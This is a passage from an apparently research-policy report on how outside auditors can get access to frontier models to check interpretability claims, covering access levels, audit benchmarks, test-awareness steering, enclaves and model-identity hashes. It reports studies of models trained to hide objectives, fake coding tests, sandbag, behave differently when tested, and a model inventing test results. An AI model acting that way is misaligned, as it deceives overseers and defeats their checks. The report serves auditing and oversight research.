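- **Modifying:** parameters, activations and attention, embeddings and the residual stream, and custom calculations that change these values while the model runs.
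- **Meta:** training data, snapshots from during training, families of related models, and information about architecture and training.

It helps to negotiate inspection and modification separately, because neither requires the other. A researcher can set part of a model to zero and watch what changes without seeing the original values, or train a detector on activations that stay on the developer's servers. A developer that refuses to send out activations can still permit both experiments.

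Bucknall and Trager counted which forms of access 66 AI safety papers had used. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine studied open models and two combined several kinds of access. None relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 papers on evaluation did. One of the 12 researchers they interviewed said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

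Yet the "research API" that Bucknall and Trager recommended leaves out activations. Its core features are better information about models, output scores and sampling controls, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. This was reasonable in 2023, when interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models. One interviewee was fairly confident that no method could yet support claims relevant to safety. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more important if the methods matured. Developers now put interpretability evidence about safety in their system cards, and an outsider with only the recommended API could check very little of it.

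Casper and colleagues argued against black-box audits. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so rare failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) can go undetected. An auditor who sees only outputs can't separate the model from the filters around it. The results also depend heavily on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. Finally, a model's own account of why it did something often doesn't match the real process. This last problem is the most serious here, because in the browser-game case, asking Claude couldn't settle whether it knew it was inventing test results.

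In 2021 Google argued the opposite to the European Union, which was drafting its AI Act, saying that methods such as input/output auditing would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their own evidence is stronger on what each kind of access makes possible than on how much it improves an audit. They note, for instance, that even full white-box access doesn't let an auditor evaluate the training data, which requires outside-the-box access.

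By January 2026, researchers were proposing standard access levels. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time. They divide the information into four types (training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures), each of which a developer can disclose minimally, substantially or comprehensively. They then combine model access, information and time into three access levels, which they match to the wording of the EU's Code of Practice.

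| | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, raw written reasoning, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters that can be switched off | Minimal, such as the topics excluded from training and the system prompt | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, sampling controls, output probabilities, filter responses | Substantial, such as detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
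| AL3 | White-box: also full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss, full access to filters | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

An outsider who wants to check an interpretability claim should name the operations they need in the request, because these labels can mislead. Charnock and colleagues include "inner neuron activations" in their general description of grey-box access but not in the list of permissions for AL2, so an evaluator who negotiated for AL2 and got only the listed permissions couldn't read any features. The papers also classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box.

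In practice, external evaluators had far less time than even AL2 requires. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half of what AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that independent researchers usually get black-box access and trusted third-party auditors usually get grey-box access.

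### What deeper access has bought in tests

One way to measure the value of access is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access mattered, since a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective while the team limited to an API did not.

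This is evidence that deeper access helps, but it is weak evidence that interpretability in particular does. The teams with deeper access had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which made the difference. A team might find the texts that taught the objective without using a feature dictionary, or use the weights to find a telling feature without needing the data. To separate the two effects, one would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data. Also, only one team was limited to API access, and its failure could have come from bad luck or an unlucky choice of approach.

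Sheshadri and colleagues offer a cleaner test of interpretability tools, because their investigators never had the training data. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, some more strongly than others. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses.

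With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text with no chat formatting (58.0 percent)
- writing the user's next message in place of the assistant's (53.2 percent)
- forcing the reply to begin with chosen words (51.6 percent)

Marks and colleagues had already used the first two techniques in the 2025 game, without the helper model. The three techniques don't require activations, but they do require more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows. An outsider should ask for that control early, since it is easy for a lab to provide and reveals nothing about the model's internals.

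White-box tools did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

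One exception was a version of the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

Outsiders may still need internal access. AuditBench measures discovery, where the investigator doesn't know what is wrong at the start. Someone checking a developer's claim already has a hypothesis, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the hypothesis was the hard part. In one case, the autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. These were a strong clue to the model's hidden habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the investigator asked generic questions about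 puzzles and missed it. A checker who had read a claim about faked solutions would have known how to use those features. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, might also use the same tools better.

*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) describes models with planted biases and measures how often each one mentions its bias in its written reasoning when acting on it. This rate correlated strongly with the success of black-box audits (ρ = 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). So black-box access works well when the model writes down what it is doing. Interpretability claims are often about states that the model doesn't write down, and black-box audits have much less evidence about those. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately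 underperformed.

### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues ask a more general question: if a developer refuses deeper access, can an auditor make up for it with more queries or more computing power? Their framework treats all three as resources. The auditor wants to estimate some property $\psi$ of a model, such as whether a reply is a lie. The auditor sees information $S_{\ell,n}$, which depends on the access level $\ell$ and the number of queries $n$, and trains a small network called a probe to turn that information into an estimate. The probe's number of parameters, $p$, stands for computing power. For every combination of resources, the researchers look for the best result that any probe design $d$ achieves:

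$$P(\ell, n, p) = \max_{d}\; m\big(h_{d,p}(S_{\ell,n}),\, \psi\big)$$

Here $h_{d,p}$ is a probe with design $d$ and $p$ parameters, and $m$ is a score for its accuracy, where higher is better. Combinations of resources with the same value of $P$ form a level curve, which shows how much of one resource can replace another. If an auditor with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer did exactly as well as an auditor with 3,000 queries and no hidden layers, access to that layer would be worth 2,900 queries. Someone might design a better probe, so $P$ is a lower limit on what the resources can achieve.

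The results depend heavily on the task. In the first task, the probe estimated how differently each of 1,650 small classifiers treats two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

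The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. More data or computing power didn't help, because the predictions don't contain the information needed. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

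The third task is the closest to interpretability. The probes had to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had been instructed to deceive in some conversations, but the probes didn't see those instructions. Averaged across the models, the scores were:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

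Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. But access to one layer was nearly enough, since the layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. Results varied widely between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and only 0.08 for Gemma, and for Mistral more data could make up for missing layers.

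The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored close to chance on lies in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure. On those lies, adding hidden layers made the scores slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who gets activations therefore also needs varied examples with known answers, or the extra access may only produce more confident mistakes.

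Charnock and colleagues wrote that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they said an auditor with black-box access might miss a backdoor even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues show that this holds for some tasks but not as a general rule, so an auditor does not always need white-box access to check a developer's claims. Black-box access with many queries may be enough if the claim is about behaviour, or about an internal state that reliably shows in the outputs, but more queries will not help if the state leaves no trace there.

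A developer could also offer to run the internal tests itself and send the results. The outsider would then need no internal access but would have to trust that the results came from the right model and the right input. This matters because the false answers in the second task could not be detected from the predictions alone.

The exact numbers warrant caution because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the level curves plot the best of 64 runs on the test data. Picking the best run makes every combination look better than it is, though perhaps not by the same amount. The study's biggest gap for our purposes is that every access level it tests involves reading. Nobody has yet measured how many queries could replace the ability to steer a model, take its gradients or search its training data.

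### Checking a claim about test awareness

An outsider would need to be able to steer the model to check one of the most important claims in recent system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview often seemed to recognise tests without mentioning it, and that suppressing this recognition led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. If the effect is small, ordinary tests give a fairly accurate picture of the model, but if Anthropic underestimated it, the model may behave considerably worse in use than its test results suggest.

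Anthropic built three steering vectors. Each came from pairs of prompts that were similar except for one idea. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that behave the same. In simplified form, the vector for layer $\ell$ and the change to the model are

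$$v^{\ell} = \bar{x}^{\ell}_{with} - \bar{x}^{\ell}_{without}, \qquad x^{\ell} \leftarrow x^{\ell} - 0.1\, c\, v^{\ell}$$

where $\bar{x}^{\ell}_{with}$ and $\bar{x}^{\ell}_{without}$ are the average normalised activations on the two sets of prompts. The constant $c$ is the same for every layer and sets a strength of 1.0 equal to the average size of the activations in the middle layer. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 because that was about the most the model could take before its outputs became strange. For comparison, it also steered with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

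The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Following harmful instructions from the system's operator and deceiving users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. These results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, tested on slightly different scenarios from those used for the card's other results.

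Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this experiment to argue for wider access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI. The paper asks for, at a minimum, raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let outside evaluators suppress test awareness if the developer does so internally. Its general proposal is parity, under which evaluators would get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

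Apollo Research tests models for all the frontier labs, so it would benefit from these permissions. Its claim that evaluators must assume test awareness always affects black-box results also goes further than the Mythos Preview evidence, which showed limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. But parity is still a sensible rule here, because only Anthropic can currently check whether the effect is as small as it says.

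Editing the model's written reasoning needs less access than steering its activations. Apollo Research tried this on o3 in joint work with OpenAI. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. (The two starting rates differ, so the comparisons presumably used different cases.) Public APIs don't usually allow this kind of editing, but a lab would reveal far less by allowing it than by allowing steering. But editing can only remove awareness that the model has written down, and Anthropic's claim is partly about awareness that the model hasn't written down.

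The minimum access an outsider needs to check the Mythos Preview claim depends on which of the four grades of checking they intend.

| Grade | Minimum access | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the published file | None to the model, if Anthropic publishes the vectors, prompt pairs and scores | Whether the files are complete and match the system card |
| Recomputing the same numbers | For the rates, the transcripts and the judge's instructions. For the whole experiment, a way to run Anthropic's vectors on the same early version | Whether Anthropic calculated correctly |
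| Testing the same model with one's own tools and prompts | De facto white-box: subtracting the outsider's own vectors at every layer, on scenarios the outsider wrote | Whether the effect comes from test awareness and holds elsewhere |
| Repeating the study on another model | None from Anthropic, only an open-weight model | Whether the method works in general |

A steerable endpoint with Anthropic's vectors built in would be enough for recomputation but not for an independent test, which requires that the outsider choose the vectors. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article, reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large open-weight model. A vector from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one designed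 to suppress test awareness. If something similar happens in Claude, an outsider could find out only by trying many unrelated vectors. The outsider could do this without seeing any activations, by sending pairs of prompts from which the developer's server would compute the vectors and apply them.

The outsider also needs enough runs. To detect a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real effect, the number of transcripts for each condition is roughly

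$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting an effect as large as the one from removing o3's thoughts about testing would take about 190 transcripts per condition. Detecting a modest effect, such as a rise from 4 to 6 percent, would take about 1,860 per condition. With one unsteered condition, three test-awareness vectors and three unrelated vectors, the modest effect would require about 13,000 transcripts in total. Full steering access would therefore be of very little use if the developer limited it to a few hundred runs.

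The early version of Mythos Preview may be hard to obtain, so Bucknall and Trager's request for stable versions matters here. If Anthropic no longer runs it, the next best option is to apply the original vectors to the final model. There is some reason to think this could work. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests than in real use. A vector taken from the model before this training still suppressed the difference afterwards.

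Outsiders can practise on open models without asking a lab for access. In *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*, Nguyen trained detectors of test awareness on Llama 3.3 70B. Steering against related dictionary features partly restored abilities that the model had been hiding on a test of hazardous knowledge. An outsider who has run such an experiment can send Anthropic working code, a list of vectors and an estimated number of runs. A request with those details is much easier to approve than a general request for white-box access.

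## Running the tests without the weights leaving the lab

A lab may refuse even a precise request for access, usually on security grounds. It may fear that someone will steal the weights, learn trade secrets, extract hazardous knowledge or see users' private data. These risks depend on the test, and many interpretability tests are less risky than the label "white-box access" suggests.

### How strong the reasons for refusing are

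Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated these risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts, some from frontier labs. Google supported the project. They call their ratings indicative because some threats are hypothetical.

They rate reading a model's internals as high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. But this category includes both weights and activations, and an auditor who reads activations through an interface never holds the weights. The rating fits much better when outsiders receive a copy of the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

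Permission to modify internals gets the worst ratings overall. Hurel and colleagues worry about lasting changes that would affect every later user, but a steering experiment on a temporary copy doesn't change the public model. Their concern about bypassed safeguards is more convincing, because Anthropic's steering of Mythos Preview made it more cooperative with misuse. An outsider repeating the experiment would produce some harmful text. The lab could reduce this risk by sending the replies straight to a judge model and giving the outsider only the scores.

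Trade secrets are harder to protect. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a single set of raw activations reveals the model's width and number of layers, and labs can consider even the size of the weights sensitive. An attribution graph reveals more, because the auditor has to know how the layers connect. The trade-secret objection is strongest for training data, which Hurel and colleagues rate as high-risk because it could help a competitor rebuild the model's capabilities.

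Auditors need user data mainly to check claims about real conversations, such as how often Claude represents a conversation as a test without saying so in ordinary use. For most other claims, they can write the prompts themselves.

Auditors also have information they need to keep from the lab. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. The usual worry is that a lab will train on the test questions. In interpretability work, if a lab knew which direction an auditor's lie detector reads, it could also train its next model to suppress activity along that direction.

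### Four ways to run the tests

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can't do | Main cost | Whom the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Read selected signals, and steer if the lab allows it | Hide the prompts from the lab, or use signals the interface lacks | The lab's engineering time | The lab, to run the right model and return true values |
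| Confidential computing | Run approved code on the model while both sides keep their secrets | Improvise without a new approval | Slower computing and code review | The chip maker and the cloud operator, not to collude |
| On-site work | Most of what the lab's own staff can do | Hide the tests, or take raw data home | Staff time and vetting | The auditor's staff, and the lab's account of its systems |
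| Transfer of weights to a trusted body | Steer, fine-tune and build graphs without asking again | Search the training data, unless the lab sends that too | Hardware and security as good as the lab's | The body that holds the copy |

A research interface is the easiest option to set up. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a full evaluation on Kimi-K2.5, an open trillion-parameter model, in under five minutes. The tool currently works only on the residual stream, which is enough for many dictionaries and for steering, but not for most transcoders. The bigger weakness is that the lab controls everything behind the interface. Goyal and colleagues' substitution test showed that an auditor may be able to tell little from the answers alone.

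On-site work avoids most technical limits but not all restrictions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers may withhold sandbox configurations, access controls and rules on outgoing data even from assessors in the building. An auditor can check a feature label without any of these, but needs some control over which files the lab's machines load in order to do more than watch a demonstration.

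Transferring the weights gives the auditor the most freedom but also creates a second target for thieves. Everyone must then rely on the third party to keep the weights private, as *TRUCE* (2024) points out in its comparison of ways to run private benchmarks. It is unclear how often developers transfer weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, including reading and steering activations. This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues, who knew of no white-box pilots by outsiders. Both may be right, because the evaluator Trask and colleagues give as an example of having that much access works for the developer.

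### How confidential computing protects both sides

Confidential computing runs a program in an enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip, which derives a private signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists prompts, activations, generated tokens and weights among the data that NVIDIA's version protects.

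The auditor also needs to check what program is running inside, which encryption alone doesn't reveal. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, containing the hashes and a random number the auditor has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The lab and the auditor each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on, and send in their files only if everything matches.

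Trask and colleagues used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on private safety prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model ran on one NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud, and staff at AVERI, an auditing institute, encrypted the prompts and judged the replies. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only the old GPT-2 model and a set of biology questions, both public. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that this earlier evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave.

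The Gemini pilot protected real secrets on both sides, but it handled only prompts and replies, not activations. Its design lets each side hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The pilot fell short of this because Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that were too hard to replace, so AVERI accepted code that it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system's exact files. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so part of the proof came from the company that owned the model and ran the cloud.

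Hidden code is a bigger problem for interpretability tests than for a questionnaire, because an auditor who can't read the code can't be sure that values labelled "layer 40" come from layer 40. The auditor can partly check this by comparing a dictionary's reconstruction error across layers.

The protection isn't perfect even when the code is open. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds significant protection. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) notes that an attestation also can't show that the approved software is free of flaws or backdoors.

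#### What it costs

McCann-Sayles and Verma describe tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, which ran vLLM-Lens inside an enclave. They work for Tinfoil, which sold the hosting and has an interest in low figures. These are the times for one of the two models:

| Configuration | No enclave | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Ordinary serving with recorded instructions switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
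| vLLM-Lens reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For the other model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, the enclave added 6.7 percent overhead to ordinary serving and 33.4 percent when vLLM-Lens was used to read activations. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) advertises an overhead of 5 to 7 percent for a model of this size, which matches the result for ordinary serving but not for reading activations.

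The difference comes from how the processor and the GPU communicate. Serving software normally records the hundreds of GPU instructions needed for each token and replays them with a single command. The hooks in vLLM-Lens are Python code that a replay would skip, so the tool turns off the recording and sends each instruction separately. In an enclave, each instruction then has to cross an encrypted link.

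But the enclave causes the smaller part of the slowdown. In the table, reading activations without an enclave takes 3.5 times as long as ordinary serving, and adding an enclave raises that to 4.9 times, so a faster tool for reading activations would save more time than a faster enclave. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes one way to build such a tool, which is to include the step that copies activations in the recorded instructions so that each replay repeats it. TopK dictionaries benefit less because the paper's system computes their features on the main processor.

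Fine-tuning in an enclave is also practical. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that training was 18 to 32 percent slower there. Hardware support can be a bigger obstacle. Google's TPU chips didn't support confidential computing in late 2025, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A lab that serves a model on such chips would have to move it to other hardware for the audit.

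Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. This is awkward for interpretability, where one surprising feature usually leads to several more experiments. If both sides have to approve new code each time, exploration that would otherwise take an afternoon could take weeks.

### A standard interface inside the enclave

One answer is to approve a fixed set of operations once and let the auditor combine them freely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes this approach. Its design has three parts:

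- An enclave holds the model and runs the tests.
- An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor analytical signals from inside the model without revealing its weights.
- A controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave, and so how much of the model anyone could extract.

The proposal includes a formal threat model, an analysis of the remaining risks and three ways to deploy the system. Each deployment divides trust differently, so a lab that rejects one might accept another. The proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested, so nobody has measured the overhead of the whole design. Pour Demain's figures are the closest substitute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what has been implemented.

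Pour Demain's own design is similar. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, an auditor could capture activations, steer the model, take gradients with respect to the input and see which experts process each token. (Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few for each token.) The system would restrict and monitor everything the auditor exports.

Those operations would cover claims about features, rates and causes. They probably wouldn't be enough to rebuild an attribution graph, which needs gradients between internal features. They also don't include fine-tuning or searching the training data. An auditor who expects to check a circuit should ask for those gradients before agreeing on the interface with the lab.

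Shared formats would make approval easier. A server could automatically check a JSON list of operations, like those earlier versions of NNsight sent, against the approved set, which is much easier than checking free-form Python code. Standard names for hook points would also let an auditor test the whole experiment on an open model and then submit it unchanged.

### How output size affects security

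The format of the results determines how much has to leave the enclave. Consider a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in its residual stream, the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. At two bytes per number, the raw activations for one token come to

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes. Now suppose that a dictionary at each layer reports 64 active features. Each takes 36 bits: 20 to identify the feature among about a million, and 16 for its activity. That is 288 bytes per layer, compared with 16,384 for the raw activations, so the output is 57 times smaller.

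The steering experiment on test awareness needed about 13,000 transcripts to detect a modest effect. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens (a figure invented for illustration), the audit would cover 26 million tokens.

| What leaves the enclave | Per token | Whole audit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, all layers | 1.3 MB | 34 TB |
| 64 features per layer, all layers | 23 KB | 599 GB |
| 64 features, one layer | 288 bytes | 7.5 GB |
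| One detector score | 2 bytes | 52 MB |

The weights of such a model take up about 140 gigabytes. If the exit releases at most $B$ bytes, no program inside can leak more than $B$ bytes of the weights. A limit of 7.5 gigabytes allows at most about 5 percent of the uncompressed weights to leak, and a limit of 52 megabytes allows less than 0.04 percent. Features from all layers would take up over four times as much space as the weights, so an auditor who switches to features also has to choose layers or summarise to make the output small enough.

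A limit on output size does little to protect small secrets, such as a model's number of layers, which fits in a single byte. *Auditor in a box* discusses an extreme case, in which an AI model inside the enclave inspects the lab's data and releases only a verdict. A corrupt inspector could make a false accusation if the lab used a certain training technique and report nothing wrong if it didn't, so a one-bit verdict would reveal whether the lab used it. One suggested remedy is to use five inspectors from different countries and release only what a majority agrees on.

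Smaller outputs also limit what the auditor can check. A list of features leaves out whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which might include the state the auditor is looking for. A lab that supplies the dictionary also decides which concepts the auditor can see. The auditor can't train a new dictionary or lie detector from 64 numbers per layer, or calculate how much of the activation those numbers explain.

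Two additions would fix much of this. The enclave could report the unexplained share of each activation as one more two-byte number, which adds only 160 bytes per token across all 80 layers. It could also train the auditor's own detectors and release only their scores. The lab would still need to limit the total output, since a dishonest auditor could submit a "dictionary" that outputs raw values labelled as features.

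### Proving that it is the same model

None of this helps if the lab tests one model and makes its claim about another. This can happen without dishonesty, because labs produce many snapshots of a model during training. The evidence about invented test results in Mythos 5.1, for example, came from an early snapshot.

The simplest protection is for a lab to publish a hash of the weights file along with its claim. The hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights. An auditor who later gets access to a file can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. The lab should publish separate hashes for the dictionary, the code that runs the model and any system prompt, since changing any of these can change the result. It also has to keep the snapshot, because the files can't be recovered from their hashes.

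A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that the lab used the file to produce the published results or answer the auditor's queries. Hashes can also differ for harmless reasons, such as when the lab rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to serve. The lab could do the rounding inside an enclave that signs the hashes of the original and rounded files, so outsiders would know that one came from the other.

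Attestation can connect a weights file to the answers it produced, if the software handles the weights correctly. Trask and colleagues list hashed layers from the firmware to the application, but the weights arrive later over an encrypted connection, so the signed report identifies only the program that received them. To identify the weights as well, that program has to hash them and include the hash in its signed output. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that enclaves let auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditor has a trustworthy hash to compare with.

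Confirming that the public is using the tested model takes a further step. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs benchmarks in an enclave and lets users verify that they are interacting with a model that passed. This requires the lab to serve the public from enclaves too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for such a service, though its stated purpose is to keep user data and model weights confidential.

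Labs that don't serve models this way could commit to records instead. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes devices that record the network traffic of a lab's machines. The lab keeps the records and gives the verifier only signed hashes of them. Later, the verifier picks some at random, and the lab has to submit the originals to a secure environment for checking. If a fraction $f$ of the records involve the wrong model, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is

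$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1 percent of the records were affected, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the lab swapped models during only one experiment, random checks across millions of records would almost certainly miss it, so the verifier should also ask for the records behind the claim itself.

Evidence from training snapshots needs the same care, starting during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes proposed hardware that could prove a lab ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. Until such hardware exists, a lab can hash each snapshot on the day it runs the interpretability analysis and deposit the hash with an outside party. This takes almost no effort, but it won't be convincing if the lab does it only after a dispute has started.

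## Testing whether the internal evidence supports the claim

Suppose an auditor with the right weights, the lab's own dictionary and permission to steer the model reproduces the lab's result. If dictionaries yield convincing features regardless of what the model is doing, the auditor has only confirmed an illusion, and better files or deeper access would not have helped. This is the most serious objection to outside checks of interpretability claims because it applies to the lab and the auditor alike. A fair amount of evidence supports it, mostly from small models, though several results from 2026 narrow the problem.

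### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much a dictionary depends on the random weights from which its training starts. They trained two dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. An algorithm paired the features across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For dictionaries with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure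 was 30 percent.

Some of the other features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but the second dictionary had no similar feature. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

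Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features fail to come back. They trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated a reappearance rate for each feature:

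$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of other dictionaries, 95, and $X_i$ is the number of them that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to feature $i$. About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs. About 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule compares only decoder directions, which makes it looser.

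The unstable features had much less effect on the model. Deleting them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable features. Their labels also tended to describe fragments of words. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the dictionaries seem to differ mainly in how they divide that region.

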